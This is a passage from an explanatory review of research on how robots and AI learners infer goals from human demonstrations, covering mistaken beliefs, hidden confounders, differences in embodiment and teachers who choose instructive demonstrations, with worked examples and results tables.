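Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much it can cost to ignore construals, which they take from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020). It compares two learners that use maximum causal entropy IRL, one assuming the true dynamics and the other the demonstrator's construed dynamics. Measured in the real task, the gap between their policies is at most

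γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

|R|max is the largest reward or penalty available at any one step. For each state and action, the differences between the true and believed probabilities of every next state add up to a total, and the last factor is the largest of these totals.

Suppose that Alice wrongly thinks a passage is blocked. She would actually get through with probability 1, but she believes she would stay put with probability 1. Summed over the two outcomes, the probabilities differ by 1 + 1 = 2. With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But if every reward is between −1 and 1, the discounted total is between −10 and 10. No two policies can differ by more than 20, so a bound of 180 rules nothing out.

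With these values, the bound drops below 20 only when the difference in dynamics is under about 0.22, which means the demonstrator misplaces less than about 11% of the probability for every action in every state. The formula uses the worst mistake anywhere in the task, so a false belief about a door across town counts as much as one about the bakery. The bound can't be tight for a mistake as large as Alice's, although Rane and colleagues describe it as tight, so their case for modelling construals depends on the examples.

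### Fitting a model of what the person believes

In the maze study, the observer only had to choose between two ready-made construals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics from what the person does:

1. Record the person attempting several tasks whose goals the researchers know.
2. Assume that the person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Q is the total reward that the person expects from the action, calculated with the believed dynamics T̃.
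3. Search for the T̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable, while keeping Q consistent with it.
4. In a new task with an unknown goal, use the fitted T̃ to infer what the person is trying to do.

A single task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do. With only one target, any action makes sense if the person believes it leads straight there, and nothing in the data contradicts that belief. With several targets, the same set of beliefs has to explain all the attempts. The researchers could also require the believed result of each action to be one that some available action would really produce.

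They tried the method on simulated users who had the controls mixed up, so that the "left" button might move them down. Ordinary IRL could not recover these users' rewards when it assumed the true dynamics, but it could when it used the fitted dynamics. A rival method that estimated the rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

In the human study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The model fitted to their play had a slower game speed than the real game, as though the players underestimated how quickly the craft would fall. The researchers then used this model to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the computer worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that spot.

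Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. The help raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate by a wide margin (F(1, 11) = 109.58 and 126.33, with p < 0.0001 for both). Players also switched between actions more often with help (84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

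The fitted model was clearly useful, but nobody knows what the players believed, so the study can't confirm that the model matches their beliefs. They may have known exactly how fast the craft would fall and reacted too slowly, which could also make them look like people playing a slower game. Fitting the model to a participant's own play gave the same result as fitting it to earlier participants' play. Either a shared misconception about the physics or a shared limit on reaction time would explain that. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simpler version. The researchers also knew the goal throughout, so the study with people did not test whether the method can recover an unknown reward.

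### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors

The uncertainty about the Lunar Lander players is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

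For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything a person does. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in all of them. Whatever a machine does with this knowledge, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

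The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and find that it favours useless explanations. Three of these fit Alice perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and this is just how she walks.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- She hates doing exactly what she does at every moment, and always does what she hates most.

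Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These three explanations add almost nothing to that description, while a sensible one has to add a good deal because it says what Alice likes and what she overlooks. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't tell us which of the two is right.

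Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold for languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. It has not been proved that a sensible account must be more complex. The argument for this conjecture is that humans have many biases and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them.

The objection also applies to inverse construal if the observer assumes only that Alice plans well and that any mistakes she makes are in her beliefs. Take any reward function that isn't the same in every state. Suppose Alice believes that whatever she is about to do will take her to the best state by that function, and that anything else will take her to the worst. Then her behaviour is optimal given her beliefs, whichever function we chose. The observer therefore also has to limit which beliefs Alice might hold.

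### Limiting what the person might believe

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions. Those who reply to the objection all accept this, but they disagree about which assumptions to make.

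One option is to specify in advance which construals are plausible. The theory of Ho and colleagues suggests a way to do this, since it predicts that people will omit details that make little difference to the outcome. But the observer's conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. The joint observer in Alice's case began with a 50% chance that she didn't know about the buildings, and ended up 91% sure that she preferred the bakery. If it had begun with a 10% chance, it would have ended up 68% sure. With a 1% chance, it would have been only 21% sure, and would have concluded that she probably likes fast food.

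People also differ in what they overlook. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that the influence of spatial attention on maze representations varies considerably between people. Banerjee and colleagues estimate such tendencies for each individual by adding a bias to the construal rule and searching for the biases that best explain the person's driving. A driver from North Dakota, for example, might be quicker to notice ice than one from southern California. In tests with 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, the method recovered the biases from 80 recorded drives per driver (about 12 minutes in all).

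The errors that matter most may be the hardest to detect this way. In the small grid, the researchers could estimate a bias about cones well but a bias about parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver biased towards ignoring parked cars will usually take them into account, so the bias rarely shows. The method also assumes the reward is known and infers only the bias, and the researchers have not tested it on human drivers yet.

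When the learner knows what mistake someone is making, the mistake can be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could reach either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behavior doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist reveals her preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger one.

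### Starting from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues avoid the objection by using tasks where the goal is known. If the researchers know that a player wants to land between the flags, any mistake must come from the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well this idea works when the learner doesn't know what kind of bias to expect. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's whole planning process, then used it to infer rewards in grids where the rewards were unknown.

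The 12 simulated demonstrators included short-sighted planners, planners who gave in to temptation, and planners who were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a robot would collect if it planned well using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

| How the learner treats the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
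|---|---|
| Assumes the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes the demonstrator is optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. With nothing to favour sensible explanations, the network found rewards that were almost worthless. Yet it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, more than any other method. So a learner's ability to predict what someone will do is no evidence that it has understood what the person wants.

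The successful rows are less encouraging than they look. Part of the gain over the fixed assumptions comes from handling random errors. For the four demonstrators with false beliefs about how reliable their moves were, the jointly trained network beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by at most about two percentage points. The network was also a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning method, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. Although the exact method assumed near-optimal behaviour, it also beat the learned planners for every biased demonstrator who made no random errors. For some who did make random errors, its score fell below 10%. The researchers concluded that learners would need some middle ground between assuming a bias and learning everything from data.

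Better networks could reduce the planning error, but the approach also requires that people make the same kinds of mistakes in new tasks as in old ones. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have habits specific to particular tasks. Someone who misjudges how a robot arm swings may have no false beliefs about coffee. Small errors in the assumed or learned planner also matter. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which also learns the link between behaviour and reward from data, cites a proof that in tasks with continuous actions, even tiny errors in the model of behaviour can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters.

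### Other evidence of what someone believes

An observer who wonders whether Alice knows about the unlocked building could ask her, or tell her about it and watch where she goes next. If she heads for the bakery, ignorance becomes a much better explanation of her earlier trips. In principle, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies to her answers too, because speaking is behaviour. But it is easier to accept that people usually answer such questions honestly than to accept a complete theory of their biases.

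*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses requests in a similar way. The robot picks out features that the teacher may have neglected in the initial demonstrations and asks her to attend to them in new ones. It then fits one reward function to both sets, but assumes a different level of care for each feature in each set. If the woman ignores the cable at first but steers around it when the robot asks her to attend to it, the robot need not treat her earlier carelessness as evidence that she doesn't mind.

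What a person could have seen is also evidence of what they believe. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together from its actions. The formula weighs each combination of goal and beliefs by how plausible the goal is, how well the beliefs fit what the agent could observe, and how well the actions fit both. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach to beliefs about where objects are. The modelled person starts by treating every location as possible and updates as she looks around.

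Assuming that people's beliefs depend on what they have observed rules out many of the strange beliefs that make the objection powerful. If Alice has never passed the building or heard about it, we have good reason to think she doesn't know it is open. But a person's observations are a better guide to what they don't know than to how they construe a problem. People could see every obstacle in Ho and colleagues' mazes while they planned, and they still left some out of their construals.

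Two recent papers continue the research on inferring beliefs and preferences together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings together IRL and methods economists use to explain sequences of choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error, including that of Reddy and colleagues, assume the person's policy stays the same over time. But teachers improve with practice. Once Alice discovers the unlocked building, she will start going to the bakery, and an observer who assumes she knew about the building all along will think her tastes have changed.

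## What if teacher and learner have different senses, bodies or information?

A teacher who has the facts right and plans well can still mislead a learner that lacks some of her information. A driver who sees a child run into the road will brake. If the recording omits the child, the learner attributes the braking to something else in the recording.

### A hidden pedestrian and a visible brake light

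Suppose a driver brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian in the road. The chance that someone will be in the road a second from now is 1% if the road is clear and 90% if someone is already in it. A pillar hides the road from the car's camera, but the camera records a dashboard light that shows whether the driver was braking one second ago.

Over a long drive, she brakes for one second in every 11. She brakes 90% of the time when the light is on and 1% of the time when it is off. A learner with the rule "brake if the light is on, and not otherwise" therefore predicts her actions correctly 98.2% of the time. But a car that follows this rule will never brake, because its light is off when it sets out and only braking can turn it on.

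A clone could instead copy the driver's probabilities, braking with probability 0.9 when the light is on and 0.01 when it is off. It would stop as often as the driver does, and for as long. But its stops would be unrelated to pedestrians, so it would brake during only 9% of the seconds when someone is in the road. More recordings would make the probabilities more exact but wouldn't raise the 9%. Covering the light wouldn't help either, because nothing else in the recording indicates when to brake. An inverse reinforcement learner with the same recording would have to infer some reward for stopping on an empty road.

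### Causal confusion when the cause is visible

The brake light can mislead a learner even when the camera records the pedestrian. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of a driving network. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and learns to brake when the brake light is on. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked, and learns to brake for the pedestrian. In the invented example above, if the network recognises pedestrians correctly in 95% of images, the light is the better predictor at 98.2%, so training the network to match the recorded actions as closely as possible favours the light.

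The researchers tested the idea on five standard tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained networks on the same demonstrations, with and without an indicator of the expert's previous action (in the Atari games, a number in the corner of the screen). All the networks almost perfectly predicted the expert's actions in demonstrations they hadn't been trained on. But the networks with the indicator either needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the indicator made better predictions than the one without it but scored lower.

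De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's results from a near-photorealistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the clearer result. Neither experiment involves a missing feature. In both, an engineer who checked only the prediction error would choose the worse driver.

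Their remedy is to find out which variables the expert responds to:

1. Treat each of the n variables as either a cause of the expert's actions or not. This gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Train one network for all of these sets by switching variables off at random and telling the network which ones are off.
3. Score some of the sets. The researchers can let the network act with each set and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in states where the sets lead to different actions.
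4. Use the scores to estimate how much each variable helps, and keep the ones that do.

Estimating the variables separately in step 4 makes the search manageable. The researchers described Pong with 30 variables, so they would otherwise have had to score about a billion sets. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, the method closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other Atari game, it matched a network that used the same kind of image description without the indicator.

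This remedy requires either a reward signal or an expert available to answer questions, and learning from demonstration is supposed to need neither. Asking the expert didn't work at all in the Atari games. The variables also have to separate causes from misleading cues. When the researchers deliberately mixed the variables in the hill-climbing task, the score with expert questions fell from −140 to −165. Most importantly, the true cause has to be among the variables, so the method can't identify a pedestrian hidden behind a pillar as the cause.

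Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that repeat the previous action, using only the recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use the engineer's ability to choose the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a variable that influences the expert, and they apply it to two simple control tasks.

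### When copying can still succeed

A learner doesn't always need all of the teacher's information. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when it can imitate with less. They start with drone footage of a highway. A driver adjusts her speed to the position and tail light of the car in front, but the drone films from above and doesn't record the tail light.

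In a toy version of the driving example, every quantity has two possible values. The right action depends on whether the tail light's value matches the position's, and the light is on half the time at either position. The driver sees the light, always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. The footage doesn't show the light, so she appears to take each action half the time at either position. A learner that copies those frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that uses only the position.

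The general condition uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Deleting the arrows that lead out of the teacher's action leaves only the connections between action and outcome that don't come from the action's own effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that the diagram guarantees successful imitation if and only if the learner observes some set of variables that blocks all of these remaining connections. The learner should then match the teacher's probability of taking each action given those variables and ignore everything else. The example of the driver and the hidden pedestrian doesn't meet this condition, because the pedestrian influences both whether she brakes and whether braking is a good idea, and nothing in the recording blocks that connection.

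A second highway example passes the test. This time the tail light influences the driver's speed but has no direct effect on the outcome. The learner also observes whether a car in the next lane is braking, which depends on both the tail light and the weather:

driver's speed ← tail light → neighbour's braking ← weather → outcome

The footage doesn't show the tail light or the weather. A learner that uses only the speed of the car in front does as well as the driver, because any hidden influence on her choice affects the outcome only through that choice. If the learner also uses the neighbour's braking, its speed will vary with the weather, which the driver's never did, and its results will differ from hers.

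Zhang and colleagues trained both learners on a modified version of the drone data and measured the distance between the distribution of each learner's rewards and the driver's. It was 0.0018 for the learner that ignored the neighbour and 0.2937 for the one that used it. The first learner succeeded without knowing what the driver was responding to, and adding an accurate observation made the result worse.

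The condition is strict because it requires success in every system that fits the diagram. When it fails, a learner can sometimes still match the teacher's results by steering an observed quantity through which the action affects the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences of actions. In both cases, someone has to supply a correct diagram.

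*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to longer tasks, including one in which a simulated ant-like robot walks through a maze. The expert controller receives the direction the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. In the recordings, an eastward gust moves the compass and also makes the expert turn right, so an ordinary learner turns right whenever the compass points east. When the wind changes, the learner walks into walls.

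Across the tasks, methods that ignored causes almost never succeeded. The new methods, which leave out misleading readings such as the compass, reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Small errors still accumulated even with the right variables, so the success rate of behavioural cloning with the same correction fell from 89% of the expert's in a medium-sized maze to 71% in a large one and 31% when a humanoid robot replaced the ant.

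Tagor and colleagues designed these environments, so they knew which readings to exclude, and they made the wind behave differently after training. The near-zero scores therefore show that ordinary imitation can fail badly, but they don't measure how often it does. The good results are more encouraging because they came without the guarantee. The strict condition doesn't hold in the maze, since the learner lacks the robot's direction, but the remaining variables were informative enough to get the robot to its goal.

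### Answers that depend on facts the model lacks

Training a language model on example answers can create the same problem. Suppose the examples include 1,000 questions about where someone was born. The model already knows 700 of the answers, and the person who wrote the examples looked up the other 300. For those 300, the model has no basis for choosing a town. But all 1,000 answers confidently name one. The model can learn this pattern perfectly, and will then name a town just as confidently for someone it knows nothing about, even though the writer only stated what she knew. Her knowledge plays the same role as the hidden pedestrian.

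In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned new answers more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new answers, it became more likely to get facts it had known before wrong, roughly in proportion to the number of new answers learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

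Kang and colleagues, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was trained to give to other unfamiliar questions. Training it to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions in its training data therefore makes it more likely to admit ignorance. In terms of the highway example, the demonstrated answer now depends on something the learner has access to, namely whether it knows the fact. This works only to the extent that the model can detect its own ignorance.

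Unfamiliar facts in the training examples are probably not the only cause of confident errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that a model will make some false statements after its initial training on text, even if the text contains no errors. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then reward the model for guessing. If this is right, removing unfamiliar facts from the examples would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

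### Demonstrations from a different body

A learner may also observe everything relevant and still be unable to do what the teacher did. The woman at the desk carries her mug with five fingers and a turn of the wrist. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has to find another movement that does the same job. A video of her doesn't record her joint movements, and her hand may hide where it touches the mug.

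One approach is to convert each demonstration into the form it would have had if the robot had given it. *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for videos of people. The software estimates the positions of the hand and the objects, rebuilds the scene in a simulator, fits the grasp to the robot's gripper and makes a simulated copy of the robot perform the task. The result includes the robot's joint movements and the views from cameras on its head and wrists.

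The researchers first taught their model to follow demonstrations in this form, using pairs drawn from 1.2 million robot recordings. For each new kind of demonstrator, they then trained a small add-on called an adapter on 200 paired examples to correct for differences that remained after conversion. They tested the model on 12 tasks absent from its main training. For six of these tasks, they first trained it on 20 demonstrations of each. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

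| Source of the demonstration | Success with conversion only | Success with conversion and adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The same robot | not applicable | 65.1% |
| Simulated copy of the robot | 31.8% | 59.1% |
| Video of a person | 32.2% | 57.9% |
| Person using a handheld gripper | 13.1% | 55.1% |
| Astribot S1 robot | 1.5% | 51.0% |
| Spirit Moz1 robot | 1.4% | 48.2% |

Demonstrations from the other two robots were almost useless until the researchers added the adapters, even though the movements were in the right format. Videos of people worked much better, probably because the simulator had already replaced the person with a copy of the robot.

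In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on a mixture of human and robot demonstrations in which only the humans showed how to open and close things. When they put all the movements into a common format, the robot scored 0 out of 100 on these skills. It sometimes made the pick-and-place movements from the robot demonstrations instead.

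Their own method, H2RB, scored 62.7. It trains the model to include the positions of the wrist and fingertips in its description of an image, whether the hand is human or robotic. It also uses a shared code for movements, with separate decoders for human and robot data. Without the shared code, the score on opening and closing was again 0, while performance on new objects fell less. Putting human and robot actions in the same format is therefore not enough to make the learner treat them as the same thing.

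Collecting matched pairs of human and robot demonstrations is expensive. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes WATCH, a method that uses pairs of human demonstrations instead. Software pairs clips that show the same kind of activity and similar hand movements, often with different people in different places. The model receives one clip, with its actions, and the opening image of the other, and has to predict the second clip's actions and images. Copying the first clip's appearance won't help, since the scenes differ.

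To see whether this teaches the model anything about robots, the researchers trained a second model in the same way on pairs of robot demonstrations. They used half of a set of test clips to align the two models' internal descriptions, and the other half to check how often a clip's description in one model was closest to the same clip's description in the other. This happened for 76% of human clips and 60% of robot clips, compared with 21% and 19% for the video model before this training. The model trained on people therefore described movements much as the model trained on robots did.

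WATCH also improved performance. After further training on robot data, a robot shown a human demonstration succeeded in 68.3% of trials on one benchmark, compared with 40.9% without WATCH. In unfamiliar layouts, its success rate rose from 18.3% to 40.8%. Training on the same human videos without pairing them gave an overall success rate of 51.2%, so much of the gain came from relating one demonstration to another.

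These methods transfer skill across bodies and cameras, but they do not yet provide evidence about values, because their scores measure only whether the robot completes a task or how far it gets. Any2Act comes closest to testing how a robot performs a task, with one that requires an unusual pinching grasp. The robot succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 24% and 28% for two models that followed instructions in words after training on 50 demonstrations of the task. However, the robot needed the grasp to succeed. A test of values would need to allow two ways to finish the task, such as carrying the mug over the laptop or around it, and check whether the robot uses the one the person prefers.

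### Teachers whose controls limit them

Sometimes the robot can do more than the teacher can show it. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who operates a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. Her demonstrations are slow and jerky, though the arm could move smoothly along several axes at once. A robot trained by behavioural cloning copies her slow, jerky movements.

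Li and colleagues use only the states the teacher passes through, not her actions. A state n steps before the goal gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot's reward for each move is the increase in this score. In earlier methods of this kind, states the teacher never visited scored close to zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The new method lets the robot explore, identifies states on its path whose scores a network can predict confidently, and fills in the scores between them.

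On a five-by-five grid, the teacher can't move diagonally, so she goes along the top row and down the right-hand column, reaching the goal in eight moves. With δ at 0.9, the start scores 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 and the goal scores 1. The robot can move diagonally and tries a four-move path. Halfway along it, the filled-in score is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The score rises by 0.57 on both routes, but the diagonal takes half as many moves, so discounting makes it the better route.

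On a real robot arm, this method picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a behavioural clone took 100. In a simulated maze where the teacher could accelerate only gently, the method succeeded every time, while behavioural cloning succeeded 12% of the time. The researchers note that the method suits tasks with a specific goal state.

The method also assumes that the teacher took a roundabout route because of her controls, but the woman at the desk took one because she didn't want coffee on her laptop. A robot that learned only her progress towards the goal could discover that the straight route is quicker, and the filled-in scores would reward it for passing over the laptop. The learner needs to know what the controls allowed to distinguish these cases. Her detour is weak evidence of what she wants if the joystick couldn't have moved the mug straight across the desk. But if it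 could have, she chose the detour, and a learner that removes it to save time discards evidence of what she values.

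## Can the teacher choose demonstrations that suit the learner?

A teacher who can guess how the learner will misread her can choose demonstrations to try to prevent that. After steering her mug around the laptop, the woman could put the laptop in a drawer and carry the mug straight across the empty desk. She would make the second trip only to teach the robot. If the robot records where the laptop is, the two trips together show that she doesn't simply prefer the longer route.

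### Doing a task and showing it

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference between doing and showing with a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. The robot watches a person make one trip. Someone who only wants to get across is equally likely to take either route if the grass is open to walkers, and takes the pavement if it is off limits. If the robot starts with even odds that the grass is open, seeing her on the grass makes it certain, while seeing her on the pavement lowers the probability only to 1/3. So a person who wants to show that the grass is open should walk on it, even though the pavement would serve her just as well.

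Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this idea into a model of teaching. The teacher imagines a learner that sees a course of action j and infers the reward function by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that she is only doing the task. She then chooses j with probability

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_learner(R | j)^α,

where R is the true reward function and α measures how strongly she favours the most informative option. When the grass is open, the learner's probability for the truth is 1 after the grass route and 1/3 after the pavement. With α = 1, the teacher takes the grass 75% of the time, and with α = 4 about 99% of the time. Someone who was only crossing would take it half the time.

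The researchers tested whether people teach like this. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal themselves, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. To reach a goal above and to the right, people with a partner tended to go up first, because going right first would have looked like heading for a different goal. In trials where the model predicted a difference between the groups, people with a partner chose the more revealing route in 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for people without one.

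In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which were which. Those who were showing the task took detours to walk on safe coloured tiles, and some paced back and forth on them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of those who were showing it.

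This result is less general than it seems because the researchers restricted the algorithm to weights of zero or less for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, an algorithm that saw someone pace back and forth on an orange tile could infer that she likes orange tiles. If the woman moved her mug back and forth above an old newspaper to show that spills there don't matter, an unrestricted robot might learn to hover over newspapers. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, and people may not adapt in the same way for a machine.

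### One reward that only the person knows

In the tile game, the teacher could add steps on safe tiles to a demonstration without penalty. When a better lesson does require worse performance, the teacher has to decide how much performance to give up. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a cooperative game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

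The robot's objective is to maximise the teacher's reward, whatever that turns out to be. In a simpler scheme, the robot adopts the reward function it has inferred as its own. After watching someone get her morning coffee, it might then try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing her some.

In the paper's simplest example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

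| Her demonstration | Value of her items | What the robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She performs better by making two staples. But a robot that expects expert behaviour learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes only staples. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.10 from the robot's.

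The same reasoning applies whenever she values 92 staples at less than 51, which is the combined value of the one of each that she makes and the 50 of each that the robot makes. She should therefore make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows she is teaching should still respond to each demonstration as before, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

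The benefit is substantial for someone whose preference is nearly balanced, but averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69.00 to 69.27. The example proves that performing the task as well as possible can be the wrong way to demonstrate it, but it doesn't prove that the difference is usually large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found clearer gains in a simulated navigation task with several sources of reward. Their expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

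w · φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises the path if its feature totals φ(τ) differ from φ_w, the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights w. The number η sets the balance between them. In the researchers' illustration, this demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot performed better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, whether there were three features or ten.

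The robot learned best when it treated the demonstrator as good but imperfect. If it treated the demonstrator's path as random, it learned nothing from it. If it treated the path as perfect, it could not distinguish between reward functions with the same best path. The "person" in these tests was a program with an exact model of how the robot learned.

Finding the best pair of strategies takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In their larger problems, the simulated person still taught, and the robot benefited from treating her behaviour as teaching. But a faster solution does not ensure that real people will follow the strategy it gives them. Hadfield-Menell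 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed plan.

### When the learner has constraints of its own

So far we have assumed that the learner will do whatever the demonstrations suggest. Tschiatschek and colleagues study learners that have their own preferences or limits. For example, a driver may demonstrate the most fuel-efficient route to an autopilot that prefers highways for safety, or a robot may demonstrate how to roast a chicken to a vegetarian. They call a teacher who takes such preferences into account *learner-aware*.

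One example is a grid in which a star is worth 1 and a plus is worth 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as the agent collects them, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But this learner avoids green markers, some of which are near the stars. It accepts a policy only if the probability of having a green marker within one cell is at most 10%. Among the policies it accepts, it picks the one whose feature expectations are closest to the teacher's. Geometrically, this projects the teacher's feature expectations onto the set the learner can accept.

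A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Walking takes no time, every star has a green marker beside it, and no plus does. We can then describe a policy by the shares of time it spends on stars and on pluses, in that order. The teacher demonstrates (1, 0). The learner can't accept a star share above 0.1, so it settles on (0.1, 0), the nearest acceptable point. It spends a tenth of its time at a star and the rest on empty cells, and earns 0.1 per step. Pluses would be acceptable to the learner, but it spends no time on them because it only tries to match the demonstration, which contained none.

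A teacher who knows about the constraint demonstrates (0.1, 0.9) instead. The learner can match that exactly, and earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. As in the five-cell corridor, the best behaviour is a poor demonstration, although here the reason is a limit on what the learner will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a teacher with full knowledge of the constraints never does worse by using that knowledge, because she could always demonstrate the policy the learner would have settled on after the ordinary demonstration.

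Their main experiment used learners with softer preferences, which could violate a preference but incurred a penalty for doing so. The researchers generated ten random 10-by-10 grids, each with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2. They put green markers at or near the stars and yellow ones near the pluses. Each preference feature corresponded to avoiding a marker of one colour at one particular distance. The table gives each learner's average reward after teaching.

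| Learner's preference features | Teacher ignores the preferences | Teacher accounts for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Two | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Four | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Five | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Six | 0.00 | 1.30 |

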